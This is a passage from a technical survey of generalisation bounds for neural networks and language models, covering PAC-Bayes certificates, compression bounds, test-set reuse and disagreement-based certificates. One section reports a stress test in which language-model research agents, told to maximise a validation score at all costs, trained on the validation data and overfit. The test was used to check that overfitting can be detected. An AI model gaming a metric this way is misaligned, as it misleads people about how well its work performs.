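Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, used this method on MNIST with all ten classes. They trained the prior's centre on half of the 60,000 training images, started the posterior at the prior, and then minimised a PAC-Bayes formula. For a four-layer convolutional network, the certificates, which hold with probability 0.965, were as follows:

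| Centre of the prior | KL divided by number of examples | Test error of the centre (%) | Test error of the stochastic predictor (%) | Certified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.104 | 94.8 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| Weights trained on half the images | 0.0001 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

A 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 13 million weights had a certified error of 16.67 per cent and a test error of 14.75 per cent when its prior was trained on 35,000 of the 50,000 images. According to García-Pérez and colleagues, bounds for CIFAR-10 networks with nine or more layers are vacuous unless the prior uses data.

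### What the certificate measures

In both of these results the prior did nearly all the learning. On MNIST, its centre had the same test error as the final stochastic predictor. On CIFAR-10, the error fell only from 14.90 to 14.75 per cent after the prior was in place. Other training objectives allowed the posterior to move further from the same CIFAR-10 prior:

| Training objective | KL divided by number of examples | Test error (%) | Certified error (%) |
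|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root formula | 0.0003 | 14.75 | 16.67 |
| Formula suited to small errors | 0.0028 | 14.63 | 18.06 |
| Formula with an adjustable trade-off | 0.0133 | 14.37 | 21.21 |
| KL term given reduced weight | 0.4795 | 14.13 | 55.72 |

The last objective made the predictor 0.6 points more accurate than the first, but its certificate was 39 points worse. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that on CIFAR-10 the method amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets, with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. Their description fits the tightest certificates. The posterior can improve more on a weaker prior. With a nine-layer network and a prior trained on half the images, one objective reduced the error from 25.2 to 23.1 per cent, but its certificate was 37.3 per cent.

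If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the bound limits the error using examples that had no influence on the predictor. This bound is valid, but it doesn't explain why training on the first m examples produced a network that works on others.

### Early examples and late examples

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, argue that using data to choose the prior can still help to explain generalisation. They compare such priors with the *oracle prior*, the best prior that someone who knew the data distribution could choose without looking at the sample. For a bound that grows linearly with the KL divergence, the oracle prior is the average of the posteriors that the training method would produce on all possible training sets. They prove that a prior that uses some of the training data can give a tighter bound than the oracle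 prior does.

Their example adapts the linear problem of Nagarajan and Kolter, in which the classifier memorises noise from its training examples. This version uses 100 examples and a step size that shrinks as 1/t, so the first example has 100 times the influence of the last. The oracle prior cannot account for the noise in a particular sample, and its bound is above 1. When the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound falls to about 0.15. The t-th example adds noise to the weights with variance proportional to 1/t², so the first 24 account for 98 per cent of the total variance. Letting the prior depend on them removes nearly all the unpredictable variation and leaves 76 examples for the bound.

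SGD on real networks behaves somewhat similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part, with the same starting weights and the same initial order of examples. The final weights were much closer together than those of two runs without a shared beginning. With priors built this way, they obtained an error bound of about 11 per cent on MNIST for stochastic predictors centred on the weights SGD found. The bound loosened as SGD ran longer, because late changes to the weights were harder to predict. When they also optimised the posterior, a CIFAR-10 network had a bound of about 23 per cent and an error of about 20 per cent, compared with an error of 16 per cent after ordinary training.

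These bounds therefore show that the early examples largely determine where SGD ends up, which a test score cannot show. The explanation is partial because it assumes that the early training succeeds. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants the lowest upper bound on the error should train on most of the data and hold out a small fraction.

In some experiments, they also used extra labelled examples to estimate where training would end on average. *Conditional-mutual-information* bounds depend on extra labels too. In the usual set-up, a researcher draws 2n labelled examples and trains on a randomly chosen half. If the trained network reveals little about which half was used, the generalisation gap is small. *Bound to Disagree* notes that these bounds tend to be nonvacuous for SGD, but either hold only on average or limit the error on the unused half instead of the population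 risk. They can help to analyse a training method, but measuring the error on the unused half is a more direct way to certify a network.

### The plain test-set bound

Suppose a finished classifier makes 150 errors on 10,000 held-out examples. Four methods give these upper limits on its true error with 95 per cent confidence:

| Method | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.7 |
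| PAC-Bayes kl bound with a KL divergence of zero | 2.1 |
| Chernoff bound, kl(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n | 1.8 |
| Exact binomial limit | 1.7 |

The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the exact limit is the largest error rate p at which 150 or fewer errors would occur with probability at least 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of one half. The Chernoff bound accounts for the smaller variance of rare errors. The PAC-Bayes bound has the same form but includes the extra term ln(2√n), even when the posterior equals the prior.

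If the networks at the centre of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' priors had the same error rate on the images reserved for the bound as on the test set, their exact limits would be about 1.15 per cent on MNIST and 15.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. The PAC-Bayes certificates were 1.55 and 16.67 per cent at the same confidence. The exact limits would also apply to ordinary networks with fixed weights.

### Thirty labelled examples

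PAC-Bayes should compete better with a held-out test when labelled data are scarce, because training then suffers more from each example held out. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial two-class problems of 30 examples, each described by a single number. To make both methods' bounds as tight as they could, they used 80,000 practice problems to learn the training method, the prior and the formula for the PAC-Bayes bound. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems.

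With only 30 examples, the method that gives the tightest bound may not give the most accurate predictor. The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 12 examples for the prior and were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was tighter still. But the predictors trained for it had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictors, which had learned from all 30 examples.

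Foong and colleagues also prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter, on average, than the kl bound with its ln(2√n) term removed. When the posterior equals the prior, that expression is the Chernoff bound, which is already looser than the exact limit. The difference matters in small samples. With one error in 18 test examples and 90 per cent confidence, the exact limit is 20 per cent and the Chernoff bound is 24 per cent.

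### Certifying rare failures

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the exact upper limit on its failure rate p, at confidence 1 − δ, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For small p this gives p ≈ ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion trials even with no failures.

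A system must be considerably safer than the certified rate to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74 per cent. The trials must also be independent draws from the conditions of use, so a million small variations on one case do not count as a million trials.

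PAC-Bayes does not avoid this drawback. Foong and colleagues showed that a bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can never be below the exact limit for zero failures on the same number of examples.

### Using the same test set repeatedly

All these limits require a classifier that does not depend on the test examples. Researchers can still compare several classifiers on the same test if all were complete beforehand, since the union bound loosens the limits only slightly. Using test results to design the next classifier is a more serious problem, because that classifier then depends on the test examples. Calibration data for prediction sets must be fresh for a similar reason.

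Suppose the labels of 10,000 test examples are fair coin flips, and someone tests 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. The best will score about 51.6 per cent. If they then reverse every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and take a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will score about 60 per cent on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50 per cent. They tested only 1,001 classifiers, but the last one depended on the results of the first 1,000 and could have been any of 2^1000 votes.

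The same count restores a guarantee if the final classifier depends on the test data only through b bits of feedback. The classifier must then be one of at most 2^b, so the union bound applies with ln M = b·ln 2. With 10,000 examples, the permitted gap is 19 percentage points for 1,000 bits, which covers the 10-point gap in the example, and 2.9 points for 20 bits. An exact accuracy score on 10,000 examples can reveal more than 13 bits, whereas reporting only whether a classifier beat the previous best reveals at most one.

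Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than you might expect from this example. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that accuracy dropped, but that improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards.

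### Research strategies in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu suggest that successful research strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final choice is often just a familiar type of network, an optimiser and a few settings. They tested this with research agents based on the language model Claude Opus, on eight data sets covering tabular, image, text and other tasks.

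One agent, the explorer, repeatedly trained models and received their scores on validation data, which served as the reused test set. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then received this prompt, the training data and some starter code, but not the validation data or the explorer's work.

With a 32-token prompt, the fresh agents came within 5 per cent of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. With an empty prompt, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer's strategy had about 30 non-standard settings. A 16-token prompt reproduced its performance, but an 8-token prompt did not.

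The prompt's length gives only a weak formal guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the union bound over all 32-token prompts permits a gap of about 20 percentage points. The bound also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the explorer's. The evidence that the explorer's strategy did not overfit is therefore mainly experimental.

A second experiment gave a stronger guarantee for the explorer itself. After each attempt, the explorer learned only whether the new model had beaten the previous best. Bertran and colleagues fixed a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so at most about 14 million sequences of replies can lead to the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples, the union bound gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A version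 based on the kl divergence reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. On all eight data sets, the explorers did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

The researchers also tried to make the method fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on separate held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64. The test was deliberately easy because the explorers often trained on the validation examples, and subtler overfitting might be harder to detect.

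Both guarantees assume that information about the validation data reaches the agents only through the prompt or the one-bit replies. A language model that had memorised some validation examples during its training would break this assumption. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the explorers improved gradually and very short prompts failed. But seven of the eight data sets are public, and the researchers accept that data collected after the model's training would test this more directly.

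## Compressed image classifiers, and carrying their guarantee back to the original network

A short file can describe a trained network, just as a 32-token prompt can describe a research strategy. The weighted union bound then limits the network's error, provided that researchers chose the file format before seeing the data. An ordinary file of weights is far too long to give a useful bound, so researchers first replace the network with a simpler one that classifies the training images nearly as well. The guarantee covers only the simpler network, and extending it to the original requires more data.

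### Replacing a trained network with a simpler one

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave an early version of this argument. Suppose that a simpler network g has scores within γ of those of the trained network f on every training example. If q numbers determine g, and each number can take r values, there are only r^q possible networks g. Applying the union bound to all of them gives, with high probability,

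R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + O( √( q·ln r / n ) )

where R̂_γ(f) is again the share of training examples on which f has a margin of at most γ.

A linear classifier shows why large margins help. Suppose its weight vector c and its inputs have length 1, and every training example has a margin of at least γ. We can compress the classifier by independently replacing each weight cᵢ with γ²/(8cᵢ) with probability 8cᵢ²/γ², and with zero otherwise. The average of each weight is unchanged, and the random error in the score has a standard deviation of about a third of the margin. On average only 8/γ² weights remain nonzero, which is 200 for a margin of 0.2, however many weights the classifier had.

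Deep networks are harder to simplify because an error in one layer passes through all the later ones. The spectral-norm bounds assume that each layer magnifies the error as much as it can. Arora and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time in a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10 per cent of the length of the layer's input, and it faded rapidly in the later layers. A trained layer responds strongly to the directions that carry the signal, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. Because the noise fades, each layer can be approximated much more coarsely than the spectral-norm bounds would allow. The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones, but still vacuous.

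### Pruning networks for MNIST and ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with standard engineering tools and measured the size of the result. For a file of L bits, the KL divergence is at most

KL ≤ L·ln 2 − ln m(L)

where m is any probability distribution over file lengths, chosen in advance. They allowed every length up to 2^72 bits equally, which adds 72 bits to the cost. They then inserted the KL divergence into a bound due to Catoni, which holds for any λ above 1:

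R ≤ [ 1 − exp( −λR̂/n − α·(KL + ln(1/δ) + c)/n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

Here α is a constant slightly above 1, and c is a small term that accounts for choosing λ after seeing the data. With the best λ, the result is almost the same as from the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound.

Their MNIST network was a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, with 431,000 weights. They removed all but 1.5 per cent of the weights and rounded the rest to 4-bit values. The compressed file took 8.1 kilobytes, or about 66,000 bits. The values of the 6,500 remaining weights take up only 26,000 of those bits, and most of the others record where those weights are in the network.

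The compressed network also tolerated small random changes to its weights. Spreading the posterior over these nearby networks reduced the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes. The resulting bound of 46 per cent applies to the error of a stochastic predictor.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.93 megabytes to an effective size of 350 kilobytes, or about 2.2 bits for each of the 1.28 million training images. The stochastic predictor misclassified 35 per cent of the training images, and the bound on its true error was 96.5 per cent. This was narrowly better than the 99.9 per cent error from guessing among 1,000 classes, and it was the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet. The pruned network's error on validation images was 40 per cent. The bound was 89 per cent when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five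 best guesses.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error would need an effective size of about 30 kilobytes to get a useful bound. At that size, Catoni's formula gives an upper bound of about 32 per cent on the test error.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning wastes bits on the positions of the surviving weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, avoid this cost by training fewer numbers from the start:

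1. Fix a random seed. It determines the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights and d is far smaller. The file does not have to store either of them.
2. Train only a list w of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ = θ₀ + P·w. Changing a single entry of w can then move many weights at once.
3. Round each entry of w to the nearest of a few values, called levels. Continue training with the rounding in place, adjusting both w and the levels.
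4. Encode the rounded entries with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common levels. If a share pₖ of the entries has level k, the code needs about d·H bits, where H = −Σ pₖ·log₂ pₖ.
5. Add 16 bits for each level, ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits for each level's frequency, and enough bits to identify the chosen settings on a list drawn up in advance.
6. Measure the training error of the rounded network, and put that error and the file length into Catoni's bound.

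Lotfi and colleagues' best MNIST network, also a LeNet-5, used d = 1,000 and seven levels. The entries take at most 1,000·log₂ 7, about 2,810 bits. The levels and their frequencies add 7·(16 + 10) = 182 bits, and choosing among 720 combinations of settings adds 10. Encoding the file length adds 2·log₂ L bits, which is 23 here, fewer than the flat 72. The total is about 3,000 bits, close to the reported 0.38 kilobytes.

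Multiplying by ln 2 gives a KL divergence of about 2,100, or 0.035 for each of the 60,000 training images. With no training errors, the bound would be about 3.5 per cent. The reported bound is 11.6 per cent, because such a small network cannot fit all the training images. Lotfi and colleagues do not report training or test errors, but under Catoni's formula a bound of 11.6 per cent at this size corresponds to a training error of about 4 per cent.

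The next table applies the same calculation to their other results. The 35 per cent training error for pruning on ImageNet is reported, and the others are calculated. Each prior is independent of the data set it is used with.

| Data set | Method | Size (kilobytes) | Error bound (%) | Training error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pruning | 6.23 | 46 | below 1 |
| MNIST | Random subspace | 0.38 | 11.6 | about 4 |
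| CIFAR-10 | Random subspace | 1.2 | 58.2 | about 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random subspace, starting from ImageNet weights | 1.0 | 35.1 | about 14 |
| ImageNet | Pruning | 350 | 96.5 | 35 |
| ImageNet | Random subspace | 46.3 | 93.5–94.1 | about 74 |

The bound depends heavily on the compression scheme. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning and kept the other steps, the bound rose to 47.9 per cent on MNIST and to 100 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the file grew to 57.8 kilobytes.

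The network in the last row loses much of its accuracy to fit in a small file. On ImageNet, the random subspace came close to the 30 kilobytes that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for, but the compressed network gets about three quarters of its own training images wrong, and its test error can hardly be much lower. The bound is tighter than the one from pruning, but it applies to a much worse classifier.

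Starting from ImageNet weights does not invalidate the CIFAR-10 bound, because those weights do not depend on the CIFAR-10 training images. However, the bound of 35.1 per cent covers only the adjustment to the new task and does not explain the learning on ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained priors on part of the data set, which lowered the bounds to 1.4 per cent on MNIST, 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 40.9 per cent on ImageNet. The best subspace dimension was zero in every case, so these figures amount to held-out tests of networks trained on 50 or 80 per cent of the data. The tightest certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also amount to held-out tests.

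### Do short descriptions explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues support the claim in their title by changing the data and the network. A convolutional network had a better bound on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. The order reversed when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions exploit. With shuffled labels, every bound on the error was 100 per cent. Networks designed to treat rotated copies of an image alike had better bounds on rotated digits, but not on upright ones.

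They also used the bounds to test whether the randomness of SGD matters. On MNIST, the bound was 11.2 per cent when each step was computed from the whole training set and 11.6 per cent with SGD. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the corresponding bounds were 75.3 and 74.7 per cent. The randomness of SGD is therefore not needed for guarantees of this strength, but the bounds are too loose to rule out a sizeable effect on the true error.

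Larger networks usually generalise better, which is a problem for the explanation. On CIFAR-10, the bound was tightest for a network with only slightly more weights than training images, and it became looser as networks grew beyond that size. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a better compression scheme might reverse this.

*Position* objects more broadly that a bound that accepts a large training error in return for a small file may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises. The paper also finds that the KL divergence hardly changes as the training set grows. The coding formula accounts for this, since a file of d numbers with L levels takes close to d·log₂ L bits on almost any data. The file size does depend on the task's difficulty when researchers tune d for each task, as Lotfi and colleagues did. Their best values were 1,000 for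 MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the high training errors support the paper's objection. On CIFAR-10, the bound explains why a network that fits two thirds of the training images also works on new ones, whereas ordinary training produces a network that fits nearly all the training images.

### Predictors fixed by a few training examples

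A list of training examples can also describe a predictor. A support vector machine, for instance, is a linear classifier that depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, so retraining on those examples alone gives the same classifier. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this idea, called *sample compression*, in 1986.

Suppose that k of the n training examples determine the predictor. If those k were fixed in advance, the other n − k would be ordinary held-out data. But training selects them using all n examples, so the union bound has to cover every possible choice of k examples. This adds the logarithm of the number of choices to the bound's complexity term, plus a small amount because k isn't known beforehand.

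Specifying which 100 of 60,000 examples were chosen takes about 1,060 bits. If the predictor makes no errors on the other 59,900, its true error is at most 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 chosen examples, the limit is 8.3 per cent. The number of weights does not affect these limits, because the training procedure rebuilds the whole network from the chosen examples.

Ordinary training of a neural network uses every example. The *Pick-To-Learn* algorithm of Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti wraps around any training method and makes it depend on fewer:

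1. Start with an initial network and an empty list.
2. Find the training example outside the list on which the current network does worst, and add it to the list.
3. Train the network on the list alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network does well enough on all the other examples, or until the list reaches a set length.

Pick-To-Learn has a much tighter bound than the general one for sample compression, because removing an example that the algorithm did not pick would not change the final list. A new example that the network gets badly wrong would probably have been picked if it had been in the training set, so the share of examples picked indicates how often such mistakes occur. The bound in effect counts each picked example as one error. If the algorithm picks 100 examples out of 60,000 and the network makes no errors on the rest, the bound on the error rate is about 0.2 per cent,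 compared with 1.2 per cent from the general bound. The method works well when a short list is enough, which is more likely for handwritten digits than for photographs.

### Adding the disagreement with a certified surrogate

All these guarantees cover only the compressed network, so someone who deploys the original has none. Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to the compressed network g and not the original f, because the two are guaranteed to be close only on the training examples and could differ elsewhere. Later work by Suzuki and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues extended the bounds to the original network, but their formulas contain constants that nobody can compute.

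In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain instead measure how often the two networks differ. Let f be the original network and h a *surrogate*, meaning any simpler predictor with a guarantee of its own. If f is wrong on an example, then either h is wrong too, or h is right and the two give different labels. Averaging over the data distribution gives

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ]

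The last term does not involve the true label, so it can be estimated from unlabelled images. If f and h disagree on k of m fresh images, the exact binomial upper limit for k errors in m trials bounds their rate of disagreement. Adding this to the bound for h gives a certificate for f. Each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The images must not have been used to train either network, but f can have any architecture and any number of weights.

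Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10. They set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, ignored their labels, and built surrogates in several ways. The certificates for the original networks hold with 99 per cent confidence:

| Basis of the guarantee | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.78 | 17.36 |
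| Surrogate with a short description | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Pick-To-Learn surrogate | 3.88 | 57.13 |
| Partition of the data, no surrogate | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| *Test error of the original network* | *0.50* | *5.84* |

A norm-based bound for the same MNIST network was above 300 million per cent. The certificates are much tighter, but most of the surrogates had already learned from labelled data that was not used to compute the bound. For the short descriptions, the researchers first trained a network on 20 per cent of the MNIST images or half of the CIFAR-10 images, then encoded only a small later adjustment of about 300 bits. On CIFAR-10 this adjustment improved the network little, if at all. The random-subset surrogate, which gave the best certificates, has an ordinary held-out guarantee from the labelled images outside its subset.

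The CIFAR-10 certificates are loose partly because, when the surrogate h is wrong and the original network f is right, the method counts the example twice, once in the error of h and once in the disagreement between h and f. Even with unlimited data, the certificate cannot fall below 2R(h) − R(f). The surrogate with a short description had a test error of 14.95 per cent and the original network had 5.84 per cent, so this minimum is about 24 per cent. A good certificate therefore needs a surrogate nearly as accurate as the original, which is hard to find for a complex model.

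### Partition-based bounds

The partition-based figures come from a 2025 proposal by Than and Phan, who aimed to certify trained networks without modifying them or building a surrogate. Their method divides the space of possible examples into K cells and counts the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus several terms that depend on K, the cell counts and the number of examples, but not on the network's weights.

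The theorem requires a partition that does not depend on the training data. According to Bazinet and colleagues, Than and Phan chose the cells of their partition by clustering the training set, which appears to violate this condition. Randomly placed cells satisfy the condition, but the bounds they gave were vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues obtained the figures in the table by clustering the separate unlabelled images instead. The CIFAR-10 figure is still worse than guessing, and the MNIST figure is only slightly better.

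Random labels reveal the same kind of fault here as in Vashishtha's certificates. If the cells depend only on the images, an MNIST network that memorised random labels would get a bound below 87 per cent, although its true error would be 90 per cent. The theorem, at least as Bazinet and colleagues restate it, does not exclude such networks, so it cannot hold for every trained network.

### Classifiers for Amazon reviews

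Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogates to imitate the originals on the same unlabelled reviews they used to measure the disagreement, so the disagreement term requires a union bound over all possible surrogates, weighted by description length. With surrogates of about 2 kilobytes and roughly 2.8 million unlabelled reviews, the union bound raises the limit on the disagreement rate by at most about five percentage points.

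The guaranteed maximum error rate was 14.4 per cent for the DistilBERT surrogate and 25.1 per cent for the GPT-2 surrogate. For both original models, it was below 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

The researchers also bounded the Huber loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer and is at most 0.18 here:

| Original model | Test loss | Certified loss |
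|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.152 |

They describe both certificates as nonvacuous because they are below the maximum. However, a model that gave every review a 50 per cent chance of being positive would have a loss of 0.08. The GPT-2 certificate is above 0.08, so it is vacuous in the stricter sense.

### The same images with labels

If the images set aside for measuring disagreement can be labelled, testing the original network on them directly gives a far better guarantee. With the error rates in the table, 10,800 labelled MNIST images would give an exact upper limit on the error rate of about 0.68 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, and 9,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images would give about 6.4 per cent. The labels existed in these experiments, but the researchers did not use them.

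Far fewer labels would be enough to match the certificates from short descriptions. One error on 200 labelled digits gives a limit of 3.3 per cent, slightly better than the 3.45 per cent in the table. One error on 20 labelled CIFAR-10 images gives 29 per cent, compared with 35.06 per cent. Matching the best CIFAR-10 certificate, 17.36 per cent, would take about 70 labelled images.

The method still has an advantage when labels are very scarce, because the original network and the surrogate can train on the same labelled examples, so none need to be withheld from the original. The unlabelled set need not be large. In an MNIST experiment, the certificate varied widely with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images but improved only slightly with more.

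Disagreement is more useful for checking a change to a model already in use. Engineers often round a network's weights to fewer bits to make it faster, and want to know whether it has become less accurate. The rate of disagreement between the old and new versions limits the change in error, without a surrogate or a guarantee for either version. Bazinet and colleagues reduced DistilBERT and GPT-2 to 4 bits per weight and obtained limits of about 2 per cent on the change in error. Reducing them to 2 bits made performance much worse. These limits are cautious because they count every disagreement as a new mistake, even when the new version corrects an old one.

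## Bounds for language models with billions of parameters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. Three difficulties prevented researchers from simply reusing the description-length bounds for image classifiers. First, the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, has no upper limit because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Second, the bounds assume independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. Third, a larger model has a longer description at a fixed number of bits per weight.

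Researchers state the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, or in nats, using natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. Guessing uniformly over the 50,257 tokens of the language model GPT-2 gives a loss of 15.62 bits, or 10.8 nats, per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

### Smoothed predictions and whole documents

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They limited the loss by *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess:

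p(x) = (1 − α)·p_θ(x) + α/V

Here p_θ is the model's probability before smoothing and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so every loss lies in an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces the maximum added loss to 0.015 bits but raises Δ to 22.2 bits. Because the loss is bounded, the weighted union bound applies, with its margin multiplied by Δ.

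The researchers counted documents instead of tokens to obtain independent examples, which greatly reduces the sample size. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. With Δ = 18.8, a margin of 5 bits then allows a description of 1.6 million bits, or one bit for every 76 weights of the smallest GPT-2.

SubLoRA is a method for training language models that can be compressed to a small size. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA computes the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, as in the random-subspace method for image classifiers. The best bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 70.76 for the uncompressed model. But the compressed model generated ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covered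 a model of little practical use.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed the need for independent examples. Take a token in the training data, together with everything before it. Compare the model's loss on that token with its expected loss if the next token were drawn again after the same context. The difference averages to zero given the past, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Running totals of such differences form a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. For m tokens x₁, …, xₘ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

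(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) ] ≤ (1/m) Σ −log₂ p_h(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

where x₍<ᵢ₎ is the context before token i, Xᵢ is a fresh draw of the token that follows it, and P(h) is the weight that the code gives to h. The researchers also let a small extra layer choose α separately for each token, which tightened the bound because the model needs less protection against extreme losses in some places than in others.

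With 9 billion tokens, the 5-bit margin allows a description of about 1.8 billion bits, or 15 for each weight of the smallest GPT-2. Extreme compression then does more harm than good. A SubLoRA model still had a bound of 10.49 bits, nearly all of it training loss, whereas the ordinary GPT-2 with rounded weights had a bound of 7.61. The researchers could therefore use published models whose weights had merely been rounded after training, a process called post-training quantisation:

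| Model | Evaluation data | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on error of top guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Amber | 4.51 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Amber | 6.39 | 58.3 |

The LLaMA2 models come from Meta, and the number in each name is the model's number of weights in billions. Their vocabulary is smaller, so guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits. All the bounds in the table are nonvacuous, and these models write fluent text. But the bounds get worse with size, even though the larger models have lower training losses. At 2 bits per weight and Δ = 18, the margin is about 1.1 bits for the 7-billion-weight model and 3.6 bits for the largest.

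To check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies, the researchers also computed them for Markov chains, which predict a token from a table of the few tokens before it. The best Markov chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Longer contexts made the table too large, and the bound rose to 22.4 with four tokens. A GPT-2 model restricted to four preceding tokens had a bound of 7.9, so its way of using the same context was much more compact. However, allowing GPT-2 to use 1,024 preceding tokens lowered the bound only to 7.6, so these figures give little evidence about long-range structure in text.

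### Redrawn tokens and new documents

The token-level bound limits the average loss on next tokens redrawn given the contexts in the training data, but not the loss on new documents, whose contexts are different.

In an extreme case, a model could store every training context with the correct probabilities for the next token, and guess uniformly after any other context. Its loss on tokens redrawn after the training contexts would be the lowest possible, but its loss on new documents would be close to 15.6 bits. Its description would be too long to give a good bound. Still, the theorem does not connect loss on training contexts to loss on new ones.

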